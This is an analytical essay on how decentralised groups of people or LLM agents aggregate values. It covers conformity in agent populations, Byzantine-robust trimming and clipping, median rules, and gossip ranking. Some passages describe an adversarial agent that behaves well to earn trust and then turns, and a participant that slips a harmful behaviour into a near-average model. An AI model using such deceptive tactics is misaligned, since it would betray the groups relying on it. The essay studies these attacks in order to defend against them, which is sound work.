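### Choosing between fixed options

When agents must choose from a list, a group that agrees usually passes the match test, because it settles on an option that at least one agent chose at the start. But the outcome may not reflect how many agents started with each option.

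*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) studied this with a naming game. In each step, two of 24 agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. They gained 100 points if they picked the same letter and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents remembered their last five interactions and did not know they belonged to a larger group. The population converged on a single letter with all four models, and did so within about 15 rounds with three of them.

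Some letters won far more often than others. To find out why, Ashery and colleagues reduced the list to Q and M. Agents with no memory chose the two letters about equally often, but populations favoured one of them. For Llama-3.1-70B, 50.8% of agents chose M in the first interaction, 48.7% in the second and 56.3% in the third.

The bias came from how agents reacted to their histories. An agent that had played M against Q, then Q against M, chose M next 85% of the time. An agent with the reverse history chose Q only 45% of the time. So individual agents were biased in a way that a test of their first choices could not detect. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) adds that interaction can also strengthen or override the biases that individual agents do show, and that the effect of group size differs between models.

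Letters are arbitrary, and the agents earned points for agreeing. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, removed the points and used 100 pairs of opposing opinions on social and environmental questions. In groups of 50, one agent at a time read everyone else's current choice and then chose a side. Let $m$ be the share of agents on the first side minus the share on the second. For almost all pairs and all nine models, the probability of choosing the first side followed the same curve:

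$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \tanh[\beta(m+h)]\big)$$

The number $\beta$ measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and $h$ measures the model's own preference for the first side. If agents copied a random member of the group, the probability of choosing the first side would be $(1+m)/2$, and the group's mean would stay the same on average. When $\beta$ is above 1 and $h$ is small, agents exaggerate the majority instead.

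Suppose $\beta = 2$ and $h = 0.1$. In an evenly split group, an agent chooses the first side 60% of the time. A large group that starts evenly split ends with about 99% on the first side. If fewer than about 40% start on the first side, only about 3% end there. The minority nearly disappears in both cases, whereas averaging would weight it in proportion to its size.

De Marzo and colleagues call it collective misalignment when a group settles on the side that the model disfavours. They estimate that this can happen for about 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemini and 30% with ChatGPT. But if the agents represent people, it may be worse for a group to move to the side that the model favours when 95% of participants started on the other side, because the model's preference would have overridden their views.

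### How large does a committed minority have to be?

Under pure averaging, a single participant that never changes its value eventually brings everyone else to that value. Groups of conversing models behave differently, but experiments have produced conflicting results about how.

Ashery and colleagues let a population agree on one letter and then added committed agents that always played the other. The share of committed agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2%, about one agent in 48, to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) report in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* that estimates for people are usually between 20% and 30%. With Llama-3.1-70B, populations that had agreed on the weaker letter switched to the other without any committed agents. Everyone had started with the same choice,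 so the group moved completely outside the hull of its starting views.

These thresholds depend on how long researchers wait. Ashery and colleagues allowed 30 rounds for most models. Shymanski and colleagues ran rule-based simulations, without language models, in which the committed agents move around the network. In many of their set-ups, even a small minority eventually wins.

De Marzo and colleagues' curve also implies a threshold for how many stubborn agents it takes to change a group's view. In the example with $\beta = 2$ and $h = 0.1$, suppose 50 ordinary agents agree on the first side. Ten stubborn opponents would leave about 93% of them there, while 15 would move almost all of them to the other side. The ordinary agents would stay there after the opponents left, because they would be following their own new majority. In one of the actual experiments, 35 stubborn agents permanently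 changed the view of a group of 50. On renewable energy, where the model's preference is stronger, even 225 stubborn agents changed the group's view only while they were present.

In Dhayalkar's simulations, stubborn agents did not pull the rest of the group to their view. In groups of 10,000, making 10% of agents permanently 95% confident in a claim moved the final mean by at most 0.15. If each of the other agents had moved halfway towards a random neighbour in every round, they would have covered 79% of the distance to the stubborn agents in 30 rounds. Agreement became rarer, and for Gemma-2-9B the share of runs that reached it fell from 91% to 26%. Part of this drop may come from the definition of agreement, which requires a standard deviation below 0.12. If the calculation includes the stubborn agents, a group would fail even if all its other members agreed on 0.5.

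Whether agents must pick a side or give a number probably explains much of the difference. Agents that pick a side can follow the majority past a tipping point, while those that give a number can move a little towards a stubborn peer and then drift back to their anchor. The update formula of Akbar and colleagues rules out tipping points, and the majority in their simulations moved smoothly as the share of committed agents rose from 5% to 40%.

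### Moral judgments and values

Much of this evidence concerns facts or arbitrary labels, but *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) tested moral judgments. Copies of one model discussed moral dilemmas in pairs or threes for six rounds and rated how acceptable an action was from 1 to 7. In dilemmas involving direct harm, such as pushing one person to their death to save five, discussion raised the odds of a more accepting rating by about 80%. Discussion did not significantly change ratings when the harm was indirect.

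All six models shifted in the same direction, though GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. Averaging would have kept each group's mean equal to the mean of the individual answers. However, the individual models rated each dilemma without discussion, so extra rounds of reasoning could explain some of the shift.

*The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5) on 710 everyday moral conflicts from Reddit that had divided human judges. Each agent received some of the facts and an assigned answer to whether the poster was in the wrong. After three rounds of discussion, the agents' answers had become more alike. In 66% to 76% of cases, the majority answer matched the one the same model gave when asked directly, compared with about half expected from guessing. On questions that divide people, the agents therefore tended to settle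 on the model's own answer.

The agents also lost much of the information that could have justified a compromise. When GPT-4.1 agents discussed news stories and all read one another's messages, they lost 68% of the important facts within three rounds, compared with 19% when they did not interact. Telling agents to be stubborn preserved more disagreement but hardly any more facts. On the moral conflicts, GPT-4.1 groups kept 47% of the important facts when everyone heard everyone and about 36% in a chain, but the network made almost no difference for the other two models.

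A group's values can also be wrong without anyone appearing to change. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), agents played people with assigned values and talked to one another repeatedly. By the stricter measure, only 1.9% of GPT-4o agents and 6.4% of Gemma-4-E4B agents drifted, yet the spread of values across the population did not match the assigned one. The drift measure compares each agent with its own first two conversations, so an agent that never expresses its assigned values counts as stable. In gossip-style learning, a low drift score would therefore do little to reassure Ana unless someone had also checked that her model expressed her values before the discussion began.

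## Can bad participants be filtered out without silencing honest dissenters?

In pure averaging, one participant who never changes its value eventually pulls everyone else to that value. The usual defence is for participants to ignore the most extreme models they receive, which doesn't require knowing who is misbehaving or why. But this can also exclude participants who sincerely hold unusual values, because their models are extreme too and the filter has no way to distinguish them.

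### Trimmed averaging

Suppose five participants hold the values 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. They want protection against at most F bad participants, and set F to 1. A trimmed average then takes three steps:

1. Sort the values.
2. Discard the F highest and the F lowest.
3. Average the rest.

The plain mean is 0.34. Trimming removes 0.1 and 0.9, and the remaining three values average 0.233. The holder of 0.9 could have said 0.31 or 50 without changing the result. Their presence matters only because it keeps 0.3 from being the highest value; without them, trimming would remove 0.3 instead, and the result would be 0.2.

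Sundaram and Gharesifard (2016), in *Distributed Optimization Under Adversarial Nodes*, describe a version for gossip. Each participant keeps its own value and discards the F highest of its neighbours' values above its own and the F lowest below it. If there are fewer than F on either side, it discards all the values on that side. Suppose all five participants are linked and give equal weight to every value they keep. In the first round, the holder of 0.9 moves to 0.4, and the others move to 0.2 or 0.233. The dissenter's value is still the highest, so the others discard it in every round until all five reach 0.233. The dissenter moves much further than anyone else, but none of the others ever uses the dissenter's model.

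The filter limits how far bad values can move honest participants. If a bad value above a participant's own survives the filter, the participant must have discarded F other values at least as high. At most F neighbours are bad, and one of them sent the surviving value, so at least one of the discarded values was honest. The surviving value therefore lies between that honest value and the participant's own, and honest participants never leave the convex hull of their starting values. Sundaram and Gharesifard prove a similar guarantee for participants who keep training with shrinking steps.

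Their guarantees apply only to single numbers. If participants trim each parameter of a model separately, each one stays within the honest range, but the model as a whole may still fall outside the hull. With three values and F = 1, trimming leaves only the middle one, so the three judges in the contract case would reach the same contradiction as under majority voting.

### What the network needs

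On the line with Ana, Ben and Chen, trimming with F = 1 keeps all three values from changing. Ana discards Ben's value because it is the only one above hers, Chen discards it because it is the only one below his, and Ben discards both of theirs.

LeBlanc and colleagues found a condition that rules out such deadlocks, and *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) states it as a theorem. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of participants, at least one group has a member with r or more neighbours outside that group. If the network is (2F+1)-robust and no honest participant has more than F bad neighbours, trimming leads the honest participants to agree. A participant discards at most 2F values, so one with 2F+1 neighbours outside its group keeps at least one value from outside.

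Five participants who are all linked to one another meet this condition for F = 1, and no smaller group can. A ring of any size fails it because each participant has only two neighbours. *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) shows how to build networks that reach the highest possible robustness with the fewest links.

Filtering can keep honest hospitals from agreeing even when they have many links. Suppose two groups of 50 honest hospitals start at 0.1 and 0.9. Every hospital exchanges models with its whole group and with ten hospitals in the other group, and F is 10. Each hospital then discards exactly the ten models that come from the other group, so the two groups never move, whereas plain averaging would have brought them all to 0.5. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022) describes a similar failure in a densely connected network.

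An alternative for sparse networks is to anchor each participant to their own starting value, as in the Friedkin–Johnsen model. *Competition-Based Resilience in Distributed Quadratic Optimization* (2022) tested this in simulations where everyone had three neighbours and two participants were malicious, and anchoring did better than trimming. Anchoring also keeps the dissenter's value in the result, but participants no longer fully agree.

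### Why no rule can recover the honest average

If all five participants from the earlier example are honest, the mean of their values is 0.34. If the holder of 0.9 is faulty, the mean of the honest values is 0.2, and if the holder of 0.1 is faulty, it is 0.4. The five messages are identical in all three cases, so no rule can give the right mean in all three.

Su and Vaidya (2015), in *Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization*, prove this for convex losses. ("Byzantine" is the field's term for participants who may send anything at all.) If even one participant may be faulty, no algorithm can always minimise the equally weighted sum of the honest participants' losses. It can only promise to minimise some weighted sum:

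$$\sum_{i\ \text{honest}} \alpha_i f_i(x), \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

Suppose $h$ of the $n$ participants are honest and the algorithm must tolerate up to $f$ faulty ones. Su and Vaidya show that no such algorithm can guarantee a weight above zero to more than $h - f$ honest participants. They also give algorithms that guarantee $h - f$ honest participants a weight of at least $1/n$ if everyone can communicate with everyone else and fewer than a third are faulty. In the group of five, if everyone is honest but the algorithm must tolerate one faulty participant, at least four have a weight of 1/5 or more, and the fifth may have none.

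A guaranteed weight does not guarantee influence. The trimmed result of 0.233 can be written as a weighted average in which the three lowest values each have a weight of 0.2, the value 0.3 has a weight of 0.378, and the dissenter's value of 0.9 has a weight of 0.022. But if the dissenter moved from 0.9 to 0.5, the result would still be 0.233, and only the weights used to describe it would change.

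Sundaram and Gharesifard prove that any algorithm that always finds the exact optimum when everyone is honest also lets a single dishonest participant determine the result without being detected. The dishonest participant only has to act as if it had a different objective, one that an honest participant could have. Any rule that protects against this must therefore give some entirely honest groups the wrong answer.

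The error that a robust method cannot avoid depends on how much honest participants disagree. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) constructs two problems that look the same after robust averaging but have different solutions, so every method must fail on at least one. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) derives a similar lower bound on the error with only two honest participants, whose losses pull in opposite directions.

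Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, give an upper limit for gossip on sparse networks. If $\bar{x}^{\,t}$ is the mean of the honest participants' models in round $t$, then

$$\|\bar{x}^{\,t} - \bar{x}^{\,0}\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{4\delta}{\gamma(1-\delta)^2}\,\mathrm{Var}(x^0)$$

The variance measures how far apart the honest participants start, and $\gamma$ is a version of the spectral gap for the links between them. The number $\delta$ grows with the weight of bad neighbours and falls as the honest participants become better connected. Bad participants can't move honest ones who all start at the same value. Otherwise, doubling the distances between the honest participants' starting values doubles the possible shift. The error can also build up over repeated rounds, so more mixing may bring honest participants closer together while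 taking them further from their original mean.

### Limiting influence instead of discarding values

Clipping limits how far one value can move the result without discarding that value. Suppose each value in the group of five can count as at most 0.2 away from the result. The dissenter's 0.9 then counts as 0.45, which moves the result from 0.2 to 0.25, compared with 0.233 under trimming and 0.34 with no protection. An attacker at 0.9 would have the same effect, but the limit applies to everyone, so nobody has to decide who is honest.

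In repeated averaging, a fixed limit on each pull only slows a stubborn participant down, because the small pulls add up. The robust rules that Gaucher and colleagues analyse avoid this by reducing outliers' effect on a participant as its honest neighbours come to agree with it. But sincere dissenters who are slow to move also lose their remaining influence once everyone else agrees.

Another partial remedy is to make honest updates more alike before filtering them. *ByzFL* (2025), a software framework for testing such defences, supports this approach. One method replaces each update with the average of those closest to it. Averaging each of the five values with its three nearest neighbours turns 0.9 into 0.4 and all the others into 0.2. Trimming then gives 0.2, the same result as if the dissenter had not taken part. The method makes it easier to spot attackers when honest participants broadly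 agree, but it removes even the small effect the dissenter had under trimming alone.

### What filters cost when nobody attacks

In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) measured these effects on medical data from three groups of four to six hospitals, centres or regions. The systems used a server and learned to predict medical outcomes, not preferences, but the differences between sites were real. In the heart disease data, the smallest hospital, in Switzerland, also sent the most unusual updates. With no attacker, the robust rules that gave every hospital equal weight reduced the Swiss hospital's influence to 49–66% of an equal share.

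The filters reacted to unusual updates, not to a centre's size. In the skin lesion data, the largest centre sent unusual updates, and trimming cut its influence to 63% of an equal share. Trimming also lowered accuracy, averaged over lesion types, from 49.6% to 46.5%, while clipping left it at 49.4%. In the heart disease data, however, trimming raised accuracy from 70.9% to 72.8%, so discounting an unusual hospital doesn't always make the model worse.

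Malkani also separated the damage an attacker does from the effect of losing that site's honest data. When the largest skin centre misbehaved, trimming limited the attack damage to 2.3 percentage points, but the loss of the centre's honest data accounted for another 9.1. A group that wrongly excludes an honest site could see a similar drop in performance.

Filtering can also conflict with efforts to help people a model serves badly. *FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied a training method that gives extra weight to participants with high losses, which makes their updates larger. In simulations with attackers, a filter that rejected large updates removed 22% to 36% of the honest submissions with the highest losses, depending on the dataset. Under the worst attack, it removed up to 92%.

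Their own filter compares updates with a small set of examples that have trusted labels. On average, it rejected at most 10% of the same honest submissions, although the figure reached 68% for one attack on a news dataset. They also tested the effect of overestimating F by setting the filter to expect four bad participants in a handwritten-digit task. When the true number fell from four to zero, the share of the extra weight that survived filtering fell from 84% to 61% in the worst case, because the filter rejected honest participants in place of the missing bad ones. Robustness barely changed, so a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have had no reason to lower F.

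Filters can miss harmful updates too. *Fairis* (2026) points out that the standard rules assume malicious updates are outliers. But an update can make a model less fair to one group while being ordinary in size and direction and leaving overall accuracy intact.

### When attack and dissent look the same

Jiang and colleagues explain why this problem is especially serious for preferences. They compare a community that genuinely distrusts medical institutions with an attacker who spreads medical misinformation. Both may prefer the same answers. If their preference pairs are identical, so are their gradients, and no test of the models or updates alone can tell the two apart. That requires evidence from outside the training process, such as who the participants are. Jiang and colleagues suggest admitting only credentialed institutions with data-sharing agreements, but this would give power to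 whoever controls admission.

They also propose three technical remedies, and say of the first two that neither solves the underlying problem, though both make attacks harder.

A group could appoint a few trusted participants as anchors and reject updates that differ too much from theirs in direction or size. Suppose the anchors hold 0.1 and 0.2 and the shared model is at 0.34. The anchors' updates push the model down, while the update from a dissenter who holds 0.9 pushes it up. A test of direction gives the dissenter's update the lowest possible score, however small the update is. Whoever appoints the anchors can therefore exclude an entire side of a dispute. Choosing anchors who disagree would help, but it would also widen the range of updates an attacker could get accepted.

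Another option is to check how each participant judges a set of safe prompts on which the right behaviour is already known. This option threatens dissenters the least, provided everyone agrees on the right behaviour for those prompts. Chen could hold an unusual view on painkiller doses and still pass a test about polite greetings. But a test that covers only uncontroversial questions won't detect manipulation on controversial ones. If the test includes the painkiller question, whoever writes it decides that dispute in advance.

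The last proposal is to treat participants as adversarial if their preferences are too far from a shared prior, a distribution of the preferences the group expects. Distance is measured by the Wasserstein distance, the minimum average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into another. For single values, it is the difference between them. If the prior is at the five participants' mean of 0.34, the limit must be at least 0.56 to include the honest participant who holds 0.9, and attackers can then also send anything up to 0.9. Whoever sets the centre and the limit decides which minorities count as attackers, though an explicit limit is at least easier to contest than an unstated one.

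None of these proposals includes a test on participants who sincerely disagree. Such a test would need to include both attackers and known dissenters and report how often the defence rejects each group.

### Trust scores for language-model agents

When language models exchange arguments, a defence can change how much weight each model gives to the others' arguments. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali et al., 2026) tested this in small groups of agents that answered multiple-choice questions over ten rounds, with one agent defending a wrong answer. The system's owner scored every agent on questions with known answers and attached each agent's score to its messages. The other agents were instructed to follow the consensus of highly trusted agents instead of the simple majority.

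In the warm-up version, each agent's trust score is the square of its accuracy on ten initial questions, so an accuracy of 80% gives a score of 0.64. The scores then stay fixed. In another version, the owner instead updates the scores on a random fifth of the main questions. The table covers questions that the group answered correctly when no attacker was present, and shows how often agents that started with the right answer ended with a wrong one. In the last two columns, the attacker behaves well during the warm-up.

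| Model | No defence | Random checks | Warm-up | Warm-up, agent changes later | Both methods, agent changes later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 49% | 35% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 5% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 16% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

Trust scores helped in most cases when the bad agent behaved consistently, although random checks alone made MiniMax worse. Fixed scores were much worse than no defence if the agent changed its behaviour later. Adding random checks undid most of this damage, but three of the five models still did worse than they had when facing the consistent agent with no defence.

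These results show that the defence can protect correct answers, but not whether it would spare sincere dissenters, because the only deliberately stubborn agent was always wrong. For questions about values, the owner would have to supply an answer key. Trust is the square of an agent's rate of agreement with the key, so an agent that agreed 90% of the time would score 0.81 and one that agreed half the time would score 0.25. A moderate difference in views would become a threefold difference in trust.

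If the owner scored agents only on factual questions, unusual values would not directly lower an agent's score. But using those scores in discussions of values would resemble a literacy test for voters, because participants whose models know less would have less say about how an assistant should behave. A fairer system would use trust scores only for factual claims, such as which dose is dangerous, and give every participant equal weight on value questions, such as how much risk to accept.

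## Which rules end on a value that somebody holds, and at what cost?

Trimming and clipping change how much each value counts, but participants still average what remains, so the result seldom matches anyone's value. To end on a value that somebody holds, a group has to select one participant's value and pass it on unchanged.

### Copying a random neighbour

In the voter model, one random participant at a time replaces their own value with a random neighbour's. Copying never creates a new value, and a connected group eventually ends on one of the starting values. Sood, Antal and Redner (2007) show in *Voter Models on Heterogeneous Networks* that the chance of ending on a given participant's value is proportional to their number of neighbours. On the line, the group has a 1/4 chance of ending on Ana's 0.1, a 1/2 chance of ending on Ben's 0.2 and a 1/4 chance of ending on Chen's 0.9.

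To see why, we can score each value by adding up the neighbour counts of everyone who holds it. Someone with more neighbours is less likely to copy any particular one, but changes the scores by more when they do. These two effects cancel on every link, so the expected scores never change. At the end one value has the whole score, so each value's chance of being the final one equals its starting share of the total score.

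Small changes to the rule can greatly change whose value is likely to win. When a randomly chosen participant copies a random neighbour, the hub of a star wins half the time, whatever the star's size. If the chosen participant instead imposes their value on a random neighbour, each participant's chance of winning is inversely proportional to their number of neighbours. Ana, Ben and Chen then win with chances of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and a hub with 999 neighbours wins about once in a million runs. Choosing a random link, and then a random direction along it, gives everyone the same chance.

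Designers can also set each participant's chance of winning directly. If each participant $i$ copies neighbour $j$ with probability $W_{ij}$, the chances of winning equal the influence weights from pure averaging. Metropolis weights therefore give everyone one chance in three, so Chen has a one-in-three chance of deciding the whole outcome instead of a third of the influence over it. Hassin and Peleg, in *Distributed probabilistic polling and applications to proportionate agreement*, consider this an advantage when a group chooses between two options, because each option wins with a probability proportional to its initial support.

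Copying also works for any number of questions. It passes on a whole model, so it keeps the connections between a person's values and avoids the failures that come from averaging parameters. But everyone in the example would prefer a guaranteed 0.4 to this lottery. The winning model has also learned from only one participant's preference pairs, and if the others resume training on their own pairs, they move away from it. Agreement can be slow too. If 1,000 participants, all linked to one another, start evenly split between two values, each has to update about 693 times on average before they agree, while equal averaging would take one round.

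### Taking the median

When values are single numbers and the group is odd-sized, the median is always a value that somebody holds, and it doesn't depend on luck. If Ana, Ben and Chen all see one another's values and adopt the middle one, they end at Ben's 0.2. Chen gains nothing by misreporting his value, since any number above 0.2 leaves the median unchanged and any number below 0.2 moves it further from what he wants. The drawback is that even a large minority may have no effect on the result. If 51 people hold 0.1 and 49 hold 0.9, the median is 0.1, the same as it would be without the 49.

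In a large network, nobody sees all the values. In *Stabilizing consensus with the power of two choices*, Doerr, Goldberg and colleagues (2011) studied a rule in which each participant looks up the values of two random others and adopts the median of those two and their own. The time to agreement grows only with the logarithm of the group's size. Even if an adversary can corrupt up to $\sqrt{n}$ of the $n$ participants at any time, almost everyone still agrees, and the result is close to the group's median. In a small group, chance affects the result more. If Ana, Ben and Chen each draw twice from all three people, themselves included, the median, 0.2, wins about 59% of the time, and 0.1 and 0.9 win about 21% each.

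This rule lets participants contact anyone. *Rethinking the Micro-Foundation of Opinion Dynamics* (Mei, Bullo and colleagues, 2019) instead applies a median rule to a fixed network. Each person adopts the weighted median of the values they can see on the network. This is the value with at most half of the weight they assign below it and at most half above it. If more than one value qualifies, they take the one closest to their own. Mei and colleagues found that this rule describes people fairly well. When groups of six guessed the number of dots in a picture and saw one another's answers, predictions of their next guesses based on the median had a typical error 46% lower than predictions based on the average. Those were questions of fact, though, and people may revise their values differently.

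With Metropolis weights, the weighted-median rule leaves Ana, Ben and Chen exactly where they started. Ana and Chen each give their own model 2/3 of the weight, so their own values are their medians, and Ben is already in the middle. They all reach 0.2 only if Ana and Chen each give Ben's model more than half of their weight. (*Long-Time and Short-Time Dynamics in a Weighted-Median Opinion Model on Networks* (2024) raises a related objection: people in this model never compromise, and either stay put or take over a value from their surroundings.)

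Mei and colleagues explain such deadlocks with cohesive sets, which are groups whose members all give at least half of their weight to the group. Once the members of a cohesive set agree, no outside opinion can move them. Two clusters of hospitals that mostly listen to their own members could therefore disagree forever, as they can under trimming. According to *Convergence, Consensus and Dissensus in the Weighted-Median Opinion Dynamics* (2022), deciding whether a network is bound to end in lasting disagreement is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large network.

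Adding participants who average can break the deadlock. In *Equilibria and Consensus in Mixed Weighted-Average and Weighted-Median Opinion Dynamics*, Cheng and Mei (2026) adapt the definition of a cohesive set so that members who average must give the set all of their weight, while members who take medians need to give it only half. They prove that the group agrees from every starting point if and only if every two of these sets share a member. For example, if Ben takes medians while Ana and Chen average with Metropolis weights, Ben stays at 0.2 and the other two approach 0.2.

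But the result then depends on who uses which rule. If only Chen takes medians, his model never changes, because he gives it 2/3 of the weight, and everyone ends at 0.9. A participant in a group that averages could therefore become stubborn by switching to medians, without changing any mixing weights.

### Several questions at once

When values cover more than one question, taking the median on each question can produce a position that nobody holds. Suppose three people each want an assistant to refuse exactly one kind of request: Ana chooses drugs, Ben weapons and Chen hacking. Their values are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The median on each question is 0, so the combined assistant refuses nothing, which none of them wants. This result is also outside the convex hull of their values, because the three numbers add up to 1 for each person and for every weighted average of them, but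 the medians add up to 0. Taking the median of each parameter across neural networks has the same problem, since it can produce a combination of parameters that none of the original models had.

A group can avoid this by selecting the most central participant's whole value, meaning the one with the smallest total distance to everyone else's. This seems to require comparing every pair of participants, or 499,500 pairs in a group of 1,000. With squared distances, there is a shortcut:

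$$\sum_j \|x_i - x_j\|^2 = n\,\|x_i - \bar{x}\|^2 + \sum_j \|x_j - \bar{x}\|^2$$

The last term is the same for every candidate, so the most central participant is the one closest to the mean. The group can find the mean by gossip averaging with equal influence weights. Participants then measure their own distance from it and pass on the smallest distance they have heard of, along with the model it belongs to. Among Ana, Ben and Chen, the mean is 0.4 and Ben is closest.

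The formula also gives the extra dissatisfaction that comes from choosing a value somebody holds instead of the mean. If dissatisfaction is squared distance, the three people's total is 0.38 at the mean and 0.50 at Ben's value. A lottery with equal chances would average 0.76, exactly twice the total at the mean. The extra dissatisfaction grows with the number of questions. If the earlier group of 1,000 people with evenly spread, unrelated answers faced 100 questions, the most central person's answers would produce about 1.7 times as much dissatisfaction as the mean, which is not much better than the average of twice as much from choosing someone at random.

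The most central person may also be unrepresentative. If one person in a group likes lukewarm coffee and the rest are split evenly between iced and hot, this rule chooses the lukewarm drinker. Somebody holds the result, but everyone else is as unhappy as they would be with the average. In the example of the three kinds of request, all three people are equally central, so the group still has to draw lots. A dishonest participant who learns the mean can also submit a model very close to it, with one harmful behaviour added, and be almost certain to win.

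In a method from Lee and Goel (2012), three random participants each vote for one of the other two's proposals, and the losers become copies of the winner. If there is a three-way tie, all three drop out. The process repeats until one participant is left. In a vote among Ana, Ben and Chen, Ana and Chen both choose Ben, because he is in the middle and therefore closer to each of them than they are to each other. The method doesn't require computing distances or means, but participants vote on whole proposals, so they would have to try out one another's models before voting.

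### Whose value counts as held?

If a group adopts a value that only a faulty participant sent, the result matches a participant's input, but no honest person holds it. In distributed computing, strong validity rules this out by requiring the output to be an honest participant's input. Medians don't satisfy it. If two honest people hold 0.1, two hold 0.9 and a faulty participant sends 0.5, the median is 0.5. *Stabilizing Consensus with Many Opinions* (2015) notes that the median rule with random lookups has the same weakness, even against a few adversaries.

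If there are $m$ possible values and up to $F$ participants may be faulty, no rule can guarantee strong validity unless the group has more than $mF$ members. Suppose it has exactly $mF$, and each value is reported by $F$ of them. Whichever value the rule selects, the $F$ participants who reported it could be the faulty ones, and the rule would receive the same messages either way. With one more participant, some value must have more than $F$ supporters, so at least one of them is honest. If everyone sees the same reports, the group can then safely choose the most common value.

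If participants choose among three assistants, which refuse never, half the time or always, and one participant may be faulty, four participants are enough. If they choose a refusal rate in whole percentages and ten may be faulty, the group needs more than 1,010 participants. The requirement is impossible to meet in practice for full models, since a single 16-bit parameter has 65,536 possible settings. The guarantee is therefore realistic only if participants choose from a short list, which gives whoever writes the list a large influence on the outcome.

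Some groups can meet the requirement by chance. In the earlier group with values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, two people hold 0.2, so at least one of them is honest if there is at most one fault. Trimmed averaging gives a weaker guarantee, that the result stays in the honest participants' hull, but it works for any number of possible values.

### Rankings by gossip

Participants can also exchange rankings of a few candidate answers or models instead of parameters. *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (Le Caillec, van Elst et al., 2026) does this for two voting rules. For the Borda count, each participant starts with a list of the ranks they give the options, neighbours repeatedly average their lists, and everyone sorts the options by average rank. For the Copeland rule, each participant records a 1 or a 0 for every pair of options to show which they prefer. Averaging these records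 gives the share of participants who hold each preference, and each option's score is its majority wins minus its losses. *Novel Distance Measures for Vote Aggregation* (2012) had already described gossip for Borda counts, with a bound on how long it takes.

Participants don't need exact averages, because small errors don't change the order. Le Caillec and colleagues prove that the expected number of wrongly ordered pairs shrinks exponentially. The bound is worse when the options' scores are nearly tied or the network has a small spectral gap. They tested the method on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi and on 504 ballots from an election for leader of the Debian software project. Errors fell exponentially on all four types of network they tried.

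These tests measured how close participants came to the ranking that a central count would produce, which may be a ranking nobody holds. In the earlier example with assistants that refuse at rates of 0, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.5, the Borda count ranks them 0.15, 0.1, 0.5, 0, which is nobody's order. The Copeland rule gives 0.15, 0.1, 0, 0.5, which is Ben's order. When people can be ordered along a line, majorities side with the person in the middle, as they do with yes-or-no judgments.

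When people's values don't lie on a line, both rules can produce a ranking that nobody holds. Suppose three people rank four answers B–A–C–D, A–C–B–D and A–B–D–C. Both rules return A–B–C–D. Each person disagrees with this ranking on one pair of answers, and the pair is different for each person. Choosing one person's ranking instead would raise the total number of disagreements from three to four. Ten kinds of sushi can be ranked in about 3.6 million ways, and 5,000 people can hold at most 0.14% of those rankings.

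The Copeland rule sends 45 numbers per message for ten options, compared with ten for Borda, but it copes better with bad data. *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation* (van Elst, Le Caillec and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which 30% of 100 rankings of eight options were adversarial. Copeland put an average of 0.59 pairs out of 28 in the wrong order, compared with 0.91 for Borda and 1.26 for a method that takes the median rank of each option.

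Le Caillec and colleagues acknowledge that a participant's first message reveals their entire ranking, which undermines one of the main reasons for using gossip. They also argue that false numbers sent during averaging do limited damage, because the final step turns the averages back into a ranking. But by then a false number can already have changed the order of the averages. In a group of 100, one participant who enters 1,000 as an option's rank raises its average rank by about ten, which puts it last of eight for everyone. To prevent this, neighbours would have to reject numbers outside the possible range before averaging them.

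### Keeping more than one result

If a group doesn't need a single model, its members don't all have to agree. In bounded-confidence models, which Cheng and Mei summarise, people average only with others whose opinions are close enough to their own. With a limit of 0.3, Ana and Ben settle at 0.15, a compromise near both of their original values, and Chen keeps 0.9.

A single moderate can change how many clusters form. Suppose people at 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9 all see one another and average with everyone no more than 0.2 away. They form clusters at 0.2 and 0.8. If somebody at 0.5 joins, that person pulls both sides inward until they are within 0.2 of each other, and after six rounds all five are at 0.5. Whether two communities of hospitals keep separate policies could therefore depend on one hospital whose policy lies between theirs.

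Participants can also keep personal models and let the network draw them together only partly. In one version, each participant pays half the squared distance from their own value, and each link adds $\mu/2$ times the squared difference between the two models it joins. Minimising the total for Ana, Ben and Chen gives:

| Coupling $\mu$ | Ana's model | Ben's model | Chen's model |
|---|---|---|---|
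| 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| 3.3 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| no limit | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The fourth row repeats the resting points of continued training with $\eta a = 0.1$. Gossip with a fixed learning step is therefore already a form of personalisation, though nobody chose the coupling on purpose. Choosing it openly would let the group decide how much each person should learn from the others. Weak coupling keeps models close to their owners' values, but gives people with few preference pairs less help from everyone else's data. It also doesn't help a hospital that needs one assistant for all its staff.

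### Giving badly served groups more weight

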